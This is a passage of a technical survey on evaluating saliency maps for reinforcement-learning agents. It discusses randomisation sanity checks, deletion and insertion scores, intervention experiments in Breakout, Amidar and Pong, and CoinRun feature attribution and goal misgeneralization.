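Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise a more damaging objection, which is that pure noise passes the test with an excellent score. The usual measure of visual similarity contains the factor

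$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of the reason they did so well in 2018.

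Binder and colleagues also show that a good map should change only partly when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the grass should stay dark on the map. In networks with connections that bypass a layer, randomising that layer may leave much of the output unchanged. Guided backpropagation, the method that failed in 2018, clearly outperformed plain gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of photographs and measured the effect on the classifier.

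The test therefore can't rank methods, and neither a pass nor a partial failure means much by itself. It does still rule out a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomised and the outputs have changed completely, at least on frames where a random network should respond to different things. People still treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but noise would also have produced low similarity.

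### Deleting and inserting pixels

The second check tests the map's ranking of pixels. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels in order of saliency, a few at a time, and records the probability of the action the agent originally chose. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a completely hidden frame and uncovers the most salient pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly. The area under the probability curve summarises either test, and a good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

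Suppose a Pong frame contains four objects and the agent moves up with probability 0.90. Map A ranks them as own paddle, ball, opponent's paddle, score display. Map B ranks them in the opposite order. With invented probabilities, the two curves might be:

| Objects deleted | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

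If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve for map A is (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.33/2)/4, or 0.47. The area for map B is 0.74, so map A is better.

But the agent has never seen a frame without its own paddle, and training constrains the network's outputs only on frames that occur in the game. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.95 on the frame without the paddle and 0.90 on the frame without the paddle and ball. Map A's area then rises to 0.70, nearly as bad as map B's, although the agent plays exactly as before. The distortion can also make a bad map score well. If the researcher replaces deleted pixels with random noise, the Pong screen fills with bright dots, any of which might affect the network as a ball does. The probability then drops sharply whichever pixels the researcher deletes first.

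Insertion has the same problem at the start, when the screen is almost empty. Huber and colleagues found that some of their agents assigned large negative values to the fully hidden frame, which made the average area negative for some games. They left out deletion because it is so similar to how their maps were made. A test that blacks out pixels favors maps built by blacking out patches.

Zuo and colleagues tested four fills in the game Super Mario Bros. for VisionMask, their trained mask-drawing network. Black gave the best deletion score, 16.8%, and the worst insertion score, 51.7%. The game's background gave 20.4% on deletion and 67.5% on insertion. Because the two tests rank these fills in opposite order, a paper that reports only one test can make either fill look like an improvement.

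A deletion or insertion score should be reported with the fill used, the score under at least one other fill, and the score of a random ranking. For Atari frames, a ranking by an edge detector would be an even better baseline than a random one.

### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues included random maps when they compared five methods by insertion: the blur score, SARFA, RISE, LIME and occlusion, which slides a plain patch across the frame. They tried 4,918 parameter settings and used the best ones that could produce a map within three seconds. For the insertion test, they uncovered 84 pixels of each frame at a time, about 1.2% of the picture.

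Agents that learn action values are hard to score this way because they have no action probabilities, and so no natural measure of how strongly they prefer a move. A map may also capture the state's value well and the action's advantage badly, or the reverse. Action values also vary in scale between frames. In Ms. Pac-Man, some frames had values around 1 and others around 50, so a plain average would mostly reflect the frames with high values. Huber and colleagues therefore scored each map twice, once by the advantage of the chosen action and once by its action value divided by the value for the full frame. They did this with hidden areas filled with black and again with random noise, which gave four scores per game.

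The average areas for Frostbite show how much the ranking depends on these choices. Higher areas are better, and figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Action value, black | Advantage, black | Action value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Blur score | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| SARFA | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
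| LIME (best of three versions) | 5.12 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Random map | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.40 |

When the test fills pixels with black, occlusion scores best for the action value and SARFA scores best for the advantage. When the test uses noise instead, the random map beats every method for the advantage and all but RISE for the action value. Much of the methods' poor performance under noise is due to a mismatch between the fill used to make the map and the fill used to test it. Occlusion with a grey patch scored 3.54 for the action value under noise, but its scores under black fell to about the level of the random map.

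No method always did best. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for maps of what favours the chosen action, and occlusion or RISE for maps of the state's value. In Breakout, though, LIME did best on most scores. The blur score, the most familiar method for Atari agents, often performed about as well as the random map. But the agents tested were deep Q-networks, and Greydanus and colleagues designed the blur score for the logits of a policy.

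### Connect Four with hidden colours

In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured discs into a grid and try to line up four. The researchers randomly hid the colours of some discs during training, so a board with missing colours is a familiar input for these agents, and there is no need to decide whether black, grey or blur best represents missing information. Calculating Shapley values requires the output when only some features are known, which these agents provide directly.

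This allows a much cleaner comparison of saliency methods. Each method selects which discs' colours its agent can see, and the agents then play each other with only that information. An agent should win more games if its method selects discs that are more useful.

The Connect Four test is a good test of saliency methods, but it can't check a map of an existing Atari agent, because that agent never trained with parts of the screen hidden. Retraining it that way would produce a different agent, possibly with different habits. Methods also win by finding the discs that matter in the game. An agent with a bad habit might use other discs, and a method that correctly identified those discs could lose.

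### Results for trained masks

The comparison by Zuo and colleagues, published at the IJCAI conference in 2025, covers six methods and six environments, including three Atari games and a driving simulator. They added a measure called accuracy, the share of frames in which the agent chooses the same action when it sees only the highlighted part. Explainer, like VisionMask, is a network trained to draw masks. The scores for Seaquest were:

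| Method | Accuracy | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 90.1% | 14.3% | 21.4% |
| RISE | 92.0% | 8.1% | 29.0% |
| Blur score | 44.6% | 14.4% | 7.9% |
| SARFA | 44.8% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Explainer | 95.3% | 13.4% | 30.0% |
| VisionMask | 99.6% | 6.4% | 34.3% |

VisionMask had the best accuracy and insertion scores in all six environments and the best deletion score in five. In the driving simulator the lead is tiny, with deletion scores between 19.8% and 20.9% for all six methods. More importantly, VisionMask's training rewards almost exactly what the accuracy score measures. The blur score and SARFA measure what happens when one patch is missing, so there is no reason to expect them to score well on accuracy.

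In Seaquest, for example, SARFA has the second-best deletion score in the table but the second-worst insertion score. Its map highlighted pixels that the agent needed, but those pixels weren't enough on their own to produce the action. Both kinds of information are useful, and a single ranking of methods hides the difference between them.

RISE shows how a method can score well for a bad reason. Its maps were the most stable, meaning that they changed least when the frame changed slightly. But they were also nearly uniform, and a map that highlights almost everything is stable whatever the agent does. Such a map also leaves much of the frame visible, which probably helps RISE's accuracy.

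### Matching actions or matching rewards

Deletion, insertion and accuracy all give a map a higher score for preserving the agent's output. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target because agents are trained to maximize reward, and actions are only a means to it. For example, a car that avoids a collision may get the same reward whether it steers left by 0.12 or 0.15. A map that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may include details that are irrelevant to avoiding the collision.

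They therefore trained a network to mask the frame so that the agent's action on the masked frame earns the same reward as its action on the full frame, and penalized the network for leaving too much visible. Because the game's reward is not differentiable, they trained the masking network by reinforcement learning.

In the driving simulator Duckietown, masks trained to match actions highlighted all three lines on the road, while masks trained to match rewards mostly highlighted the white line on the right. Yang and colleagues then removed one line at a time. Without the yellow centre line, the agent collected about as much reward as before. It did slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right one, so the reward masks had evidently highlighted the line that mattered most to its success.

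They also matched actions by reinforcement learning instead of supervised learning, and the yellow line was still bright. So the difference came from the target rather than the training method. Adding two more yellow lines made it easier for the masked agent to reproduce the original actions, which suggests that the line helps determine the car's exact position.

Yang and colleagues go too far when they call the highlighted yellow line "redundant" and treat it as an error of the method. The map may correctly show what affects the steering without showing what affects the reward. They base their case partly on an agent that had trained without a yellow line. Action matching still highlighted the line, which they say "obviously" had nothing to do with that agent's decisions. But a network can respond to a line it never saw in training. They concede that action matching helps people predict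 what the agent will do, and they hope the two approaches can complement each other.

Matching rewards is a weak test of a mask when rewards are rare. In Pong, Yang and colleagues counted a non-zero reward at only 1.36% of steps, or about one in every 73. At nearly all other steps, the next reward is zero whatever the agent does, so almost any mask matches it. Their method can add up rewards over several steps, but the ten steps used in their example would usually still be too few in Pong.

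### An impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that the scores from a large family of methods can't reliably reveal how a network behaves, even if the methods pass every check. Their theorem assumes that the method is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the network could be any function from a fairly rich class, as is true of ordinary neural networks.

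Two networks each estimate value from a single feature, the height of the ball. Both output 0 at the baseline height of 0, and 1 at height 5. At height 5, the first network's output is still rising with height, while the second's peaked just below that height and is now falling. Completeness requires the score to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 1 for both networks. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether moving the ball up slightly would raise or lower the estimate.

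Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features and to any rule for inferring such behaviour from the scores. In the worst case, no such rule does better than tossing a coin, because its chance of recognising a behaviour when it is present and its chance of ruling it out when it is absent add up to at most 1.

The theorem doesn't prove that every Shapley map of a real agent is useless, because trained networks may be better behaved than the worst case. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, the blur score or SARFA, because they are not complete. A plain gradient shows whether the output rises or falls when the input changes very slightly. The theorem doesn't apply to direct testing either. To find out what happens when the ball is slightly higher, a researcher can draw it slightly higher and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach of defining the question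 first and then evaluating the network repeatedly to answer it.

### A map that passes every check

Suppose a map of a Pong agent highlights the ball and both paddles. Suppose also that the map changes completely when the network's weights are randomized, does better than random and edge-detector rankings when pixels are replaced with either of two fills, and agrees with maps from two other methods. Together, these results are good evidence that the agent's output is sensitive to the highlighted pixels in the recorded frames.

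Delfosse and colleagues tested agents whose maps also highlighted the ball and both paddles, but whose scores fell to the level of random play once the opponent's paddle was invisible. The checks could not have predicted this drop. Deleting the paddle from recorded frames might well have changed the output, but the agent would not have had to play on from there. Recorded frames also hardly ever separate the ball from the opponent's paddle, so they reveal little about which of the two the agent follows.

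## Testing the interpretation by changing the game or the network

To find out whether a Pong agent follows the ball or the opponent's paddle, a researcher has to create situations in which the two don't move together. Atrey and colleagues developed this idea into a general procedure for testing interpretations of saliency maps and applied it to three of them. The results gave little support to any of the three, although the experiments have weaknesses. Later tests on Pong and the platform game CoinRun gave clearer answers by letting the agent keep playing in the altered game.

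### From a picture to a prediction

The procedure starts by putting the interpretation into the fixed form described earlier: X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B. One of their examples comes from Breakout: bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. (A tunnel is a gap through the wall of bricks. Once the ball gets through, it bounces around above the wall and destroys bricks without further help from the player.)

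The researcher then predicts what should happen when X changes, makes the change, and compares saliency and behaviour before and after. Atrey and colleagues changed the game state, which is the stored data, such as positions and scores, that the game uses to draw each frame. Because the game drew the altered frames itself, they contained no blur or grey patches. The experiments used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set any part of the state. They made saliency maps with gradients, local blurring and object masking, and measured each object's saliency as the average over a box around it. Their agents had no recurrent memory. They warn that repeated changes would work badly on agents with recurrent memory, because those agents can remember what they saw before.

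The fixed form rules out vague claims because B has to be observable, but it doesn't force anyone to consider a different R. Nikulin and colleagues suggested one for their own Breakout agent. They suspected that it had no concept of digging a tunnel and just hit the ball wherever it had already broken through. Both claims have the same X and much the same B, so it would help to write down a rival claim next to the favoured one and pick a change for which they predict different behaviour.

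### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand interventions

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that a person wouldn't notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Moving the player's character to a new position |

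The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causal models, where it describes an attempt to change one thing that accidentally changes others. Blurring a patch is a distortion, while masking an object can fall into any of the three classes.

An intervention's class depends on both the change and the claim being tested. For example, shifting all the bricks in Breakout to the left preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but changes "the tunnel is to the right of the ball". The shift is therefore semantics-preserving for a claim about tunnels in general, but fat-handed for a claim about where the agent aims.

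A semantics-preserving change tests whether an agent's behavior stays the same when it should. But an agent that ignores tunnels would also behave the same after the shift. To show that a concept matters, the researcher also needs to remove only that concept, for example by putting one brick back to plug the tunnel.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Tunnel digging is one of the best-known strategies that people have seen in saliency maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) presents relevance maps for a Breakout agent during a game. The maps first highlight the ball, then the ball and the tunnel, and finally a region above the wall that stays bright even while the ball is below. The paper concludes that this bright region "clearly reveals the agent's strategy".

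Atrey and colleagues started with a frame from their own agent that had high saliency around a tunnel. When they shifted the bricks left, the saliency on the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them right, it strengthened. The paddle was on the right in this frame, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. In another version, they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency pattern around the tunnel did not persist after either change. They conclude that the saliency's intensity depends on location, and that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle explains it.

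The saliency didn't need to stay constant when the bricks were shifted. They argue that it should have, because the trained network doesn't change and so the relationship between its representation and the map should hold across scenes. But imagine an agent that aims for the tunnel when it sees one and for the middle of the wall when it doesn't. Its logit for moving right equals the distance from the paddle to a point below the target (negative if the target is to the left), and its other logits are zero. If the tunnel is 4 units to the right of the middle, hiding it changes the logit by 4, so the blur score is ½ × 4² = 8. At 2 units the score is 2, and in the middle it is 0. The tunnel's saliency therefore fades as the bricks move it toward the middle, even though the agent still aims for the tunnel whenever it sees one.

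The mirror image is a much fairer test. For the imagined agent, a tunnel 4 units to the left gives a score of 8 again. The real agent's map didn't have this symmetry, which is good evidence that the agent doesn't recognise tunnels wherever they are. It may still aim at tunnels on the side where it usually digs them. It may never have encountered a tunnel on the other side during training, so the mirrored frame could be unfamiliar even though the game could draw it.

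The test also left out B, since Atrey and colleagues compared maps but didn't report where the ball went. One could run the game many times from both the original and the mirrored state, with the tunnel open and with it plugged, and count how often the agent hits the ball towards the tunnel's location. If plugging the tunnel made no difference on either side, that would be strong evidence against the claim about aiming, whatever the maps looked like.

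### The score display in Amidar

Amidar is a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player moves through a network of passages and avoids enemies. In the maps of Atrey and colleagues, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The game is deterministic, so an agent that repeats its route sees the same scores at the same places. Atrey and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the agent had learned to use the score to guide its path across the board, which led it to take similar paths from game to game.

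They altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 time steps, averaging over 50 samples. For each alteration, they calculated how much the reward and the score's saliency differed from the original run at each step, and correlated the two differences.

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
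| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Start at 3,000 and fall by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward over time, usually because the agent died earlier. The saliency of the score stayed close to its values in the original run throughout. The highest correlation for object masking was 0.274, so the differences in saliency account for only 7.5% of the variation in the differences in reward. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour.

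For object masking, only the correlation for the fixed score was insignificant, with a p-value of 0.20, although the researchers write that the correlations were insignificant for all but one intervention. The p-values are of little use either way, because they match a calculation with 1,000 independent data points, and consecutive steps of a game are far from independent. The researchers also kept the last reward and set the saliency to zero after a death, so an early death changes both quantities at once. This may have produced some of the correlation they found.

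More importantly, the map correctly highlighted the score, a number that a human player would ignore but that the agent's reward depended on. An agent that relies on the score should be sensitive to it whether the score is 50 or 150, so there is no strong reason to expect the saliency to change with the number. The experiment shows that saliency can't distinguish a score that helps the agent from one that misleads it, which limits the use of saliency maps for spotting a failing agent.

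It is unclear how the agent used the score. Atrey and colleagues mention degraded performance particularly for the irregular changes, the resets and the random numbers. If the fixed score did less harm, that would count against a lookup table from scores to actions, because a fixed score gives no information about how far along its route the agent is. Digits that change erratically may instead simply disturb the network. A sharper test would be to replace the score with a plausible number from a different point on the route. If the agent uses the score as a guide, it should make the turn that belongs to that other point.

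### Enemies near and far

While watching Amidar, Atrey and colleagues also had the impression that enemies became salient when they came close to the player. The corresponding claim is that this salience shows the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them successfully.

Atrey and colleagues first checked the claim on 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. If the claim is right, an enemy's saliency should fall as its distance from the player grows. With object masking, the slopes for the five enemies after the intervention were between −0.033 and 0.013, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. None was close to significant. They interpret the apparent link between saliency and distance as a spurious correlation that people are prone to see.

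The results are less clear-cut than that. In ordinary play, enemy 4 tended to be more salient when it was close (correlation −0.275), while enemy 3 had a weak correlation in the opposite direction. (The printed correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint, since −0.030 would fit its p-value of 0.35 and −0.298 doesn't.) With blurring instead of object masking, all five enemies were more salient at close range, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 and tiny p-values. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that this method showed no correlation either.

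The intervention was too imprecise to show that distance doesn't cause the saliency. For enemy 4 with object masking, the slope was −0.008 in ordinary play and −0.011 after the intervention. The second slope's p-value of 0.75 implies a standard error of about 0.03, so the experiment could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of the size seen in ordinary play. With blurring, enemy 1 did show the predicted effect after the intervention (correlation −0.126, p = 0.01). The researchers had more data on enemy 1 because it was salient more often than the others. For gradients, the slope, p-value and correlation after the intervention are all exactly zero for every enemy, which looks more like a failed measurement than a missing effect.

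Distance is also a poor measure of danger in this game. Atrey and colleagues added up the horizontal and vertical distance, which ignores the layout of the passages. An enemy one passage away may need a long detour to reach the player. A good player should care about enemies that can cut off its path, so an agent could avoid enemies well even if saliency did not vary with distance at all. To test avoidance, one would put an enemy in the passage the agent is about to enter and record whether the agent turns away.

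### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues measured behaviour, so their result is easier to interpret. They found the shortcut after converting some of their agents' networks into decision trees, not from their importance maps. These agents choose moves from a list of objects, which in this case still included the opponent. In one state, the tree's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. This led them to look more closely at how the opponent moves. They suggest that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen.

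A decision tree for one kind of agent is only a hypothesis about another, so the researchers tested both kinds in altered games. In normal Pong, where the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, the agents that play from pixels averaged 16.4. When the opponent was invisible, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7. Agents trained with a different algorithm, deep Q-learning, had similar drops.

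The failure also better fits an agent that used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball than one that used it to aim shots away from the paddle. An agent that used the paddle only for aiming would lose some winning shots if the paddle disappeared, but it would still return the ball. Delfosse and colleagues report that their pixel agent failed even to catch the ball.

In the terms of Atrey and colleagues, hiding a paddle is closer to a distortion that lasts for the whole game than to a change of game state, because the opponent is still there and plays on. The second variant of Delfosse and colleagues, in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball, avoids this objection. Every object looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows the height of the approaching ball. An agent that follows the paddle should now wait at the height where the opponent last hit the ball, so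 it should catch flat shots and miss steep ones. Counting misses by angle would be a good further test. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) that changing the opponent's behaviour lowers performance. They extended such tests to simplified versions of other Atari games and found that agents consistently relied on shortcuts, regardless of the training algorithm.

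Changing how agents are trained can also provide evidence. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* compares two training opponents in a home-made version of Pong. Agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball frequently won 21 points after about 6,000 training iterations. When the opponent tracked the ball only as it approached, the agent couldn't score more than 15 points after 10,000 iterations. The paper takes this as a sign that the first group used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. The two opponents may also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the hidden paddle. Delfosse and colleagues gave some of their object-based agents extra reward for staying close to the ball's height, and report that these agents did not depend on the opponent.

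Delfosse and colleagues think their results call the faithfulness of importance maps into question. That seems a little too harsh, since the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle and the agent did depend on it. People saw that the three highlighted objects were relevant to the game and wrongly assumed that the agent used each one in a sensible way.

### Predicting failures in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach the coin at the right end of a randomly generated level. In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton trained an agent on the game for about 2 billion time steps and tried to explain its value estimate. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's predicted probability of finishing the level, with a small discount for time.

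Instead of the pixels, the team scored the activity of a hidden layer, the third of five convolutional layers. If $a_j$ is the activity of one unit and $V$ is the value estimate as a function of the layer's activity $a$, the unit's attribution is

$$a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial a_j}(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

This is integrated gradients applied inside the network. It multiplies the unit's activity by the average slope of the value estimate as the whole layer's activity goes from zero to its actual level. The team then grouped the layer's channels into a few features and found that several of these features responded to recognisable objects. Coins usually had positive attribution and buzzsaws negative.

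The agent failed in about 1 of every 200 levels, and the team could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted towards the hidden buzzsaw and detected it too late. In another level, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. These examples are hand-picked, and explanations made up after a failure are easy to believe.

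The team therefore turned the interpretation into a prediction about the network. If a feature detects buzzsaws and the agent uses it to avoid them, then removing the feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. They represented a feature as a direction $v$ in the layer's channels and multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

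which deletes the part of the activity that lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent collided with when it failed.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Feature for enemies moving left removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

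Each edit serves as a control for the other. If deleting any feature direction damaged the agent generally, the buzzsaw edit would also have caused more collisions with enemies. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, which makes its effect look less specific, though this may be because enemies can change direction.

The edits also show how much the attribution had missed. When the team made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed because of them in 32.2% of levels. Removing the feature therefore did about 39% as much damage as hiding the buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before other abilities suffered. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface hadn't identified. Hiding the object in the game is a reasonable standard for similar work because it gives an upper limit against which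 to measure an edit to the network.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton's team noticed that the features they found described objects and their locations, which CoinRun also randomises. They proposed that a network develops features people can understand, such as a buzzsaw detector, only if its training varies enough in the things those features describe. An agent trained on a few levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need a general buzzsaw detector. The team also expects varied training to produce such features very often, but not always, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

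To test this, they trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many features in each network were interpretable, meaning that a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and had a sensible effect on the value estimate. The table shows averages over the two networks, and the last column also averages the two researchers' judgments.

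| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All of these networks completed over 99% of their training levels, so the training score did not reveal the difference. When the network was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly and its features responded to irrelevant background objects, as if it had memorised how many steps were left.

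The trend is striking, but the ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers didn't know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the smoothness of the value estimate, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also can't separate the effect of diversity from that of generalisation, since more levels increased both. Comparing networks that trained on the same number of levels but generalise differently would help.

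### Moving the coin

CoinRun randomises the layout of its levels but always puts the coin next to the wall at the right end. Hilton's team knew that this kind of regularity could distort attribution. They gave a hypothetical example in which the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Both would produce the same value estimate but very different attributions.

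Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) placed the coin at random to separate it from the wall in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that introduced the maze agents. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They also tested the network published by Hilton's team, whose attribution maps had marked the coin as a positive sign, and it did the same.

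How often an agent collects the moved coin is a misleading measure of whether it is pursuing the coin, because it can also collect the coin in passing. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin in passing. When the standard agent missed the coin, it kept moving to the right, past it.

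In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined the value estimate separately, comparing its average with and without a visible coin across 950 images from different stages of levels. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, but the estimate was much higher at the end of the level. Their gradient maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. To test whether the agent was trying to reach the wall, they made the wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases the agent walked straight through it and kept going right. The policy and the value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even an accurate map of the value estimate would have been misleading about where the agent was heading.

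The shortcut disappears fairly easily when training breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as the share rose. A commenter on their blog post noted that 2% was enough to cut this failure to about a third. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and finds that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere at test time.

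### What happened to the coin's attribution

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a blog post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), also applied the tools of Hilton's team to levels with moved coins. The coin had positive attribution in the original levels but generally had none in the altered ones. A single feature had seemed to detect coins in the original levels, but in the altered ones coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco call these results somewhat inconclusive and suggest that the network's detection of coins depends on context. That would fit the diversity hypothesis quite well, since training had never varied the coin's surroundings.

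Hilton replied in the comments. He agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, and criticized only the explanation of what happens inside the network. The network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed in the top left corner of the screen, but the altered levels came from a version that does not. The test therefore changed two things at once, which Atrey would call a fat-hand intervention, and part of the change in attribution may have nothing to do with the coin.

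He also pointed out that they had used the altered levels twice, once to choose the features and again to calculate their attribution. The interface keeps only the features with the strongest attribution, so if the coin feature had weakened, it might have dropped off the list while still having some effect. Choosing the features on the original levels and measuring them on the altered ones would avoid this. The example images used to label a feature are also confusing because they show only its most extreme responses, so a feature that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples.

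Even a real drop in the coin's attribution has two possible causes, because attribution is activity times average slope. The coin feature may respond less to a coin in an unusual place, which means the network partly fails to detect it, or the feature may respond as before but affect the value estimate less. Hilton expected a mixture of both. To separate them, one could record the same coin feature's activity for coins in usual and unusual places, then set that activity to its usual training strength in an altered level. If the value estimate rose as much as it does in training, weak detection would be the main cause. Running the same test on the action probabilities would show whether the policy responds to the feature at all.

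## Diagnosing overfitting

An agent's training score can't reveal overfitting, because the features the agent depends on are all present during training. In CoinRun, agents trained on few levels did as well in training as agents trained on many. Diagnosing overfitting requires showing that the agent fails outside its training and identifying the feature responsible. Saliency maps can help identify that feature by suggesting candidates to test.

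### From a gap to a cause

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap as the agent's average reward on its training levels minus its average reward on all the levels the game could produce. If $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ and there are $n$ training levels, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\theta_i}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[R_\theta(\pi)\bigr]$$

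In practice, researchers estimate the second term from levels they kept out of training. A full diagnosis then takes five steps.

| Step | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|
| Measure the gap between training levels and unseen levels | That the agent does as well on new levels as on old ones |
| Use saliency maps to list suspect features | Nothing yet |
| Remove or scramble each suspect while the trained agent plays | That the agent does equally well without the feature |
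| Retrain without the feature | That nobody could learn the training levels without it |
| Measure the gap again | That the feature made no difference to performance on new levels |

A gap between an agent's performance on training levels and on unseen levels can have several causes. For example, the unseen levels may be harder or require a skill that the training levels didn't. An agent can also rely on a false cue without any gap appearing, if the unseen levels contain the cue too. Testing on new CoinRun levels didn't reveal which agents ignored the coin, because the coin was at the right end of those levels as well.

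Scrambling a feature is often better than removing it, because the frame still looks normal. To test whether an agent relies on a timer, for example, the researcher can show a reading from some other moment. If the score on the training levels drops, and scrambling an irrelevant feature of about the same size has little effect, the agent relies on the timer. A rise in the score on unseen levels is more informative, because it means that using the timer had been hurting the agent's performance there.

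An agent may also fail without a feature because it never had to play without it during training. Retraining an agent with the feature hidden shows whether it could have learned to. If the new agent can't learn even the training levels, the feature may be something the game requires, like the ball in Pong. The retrained agents also need a control, such as agents trained with a different part of the screen hidden.

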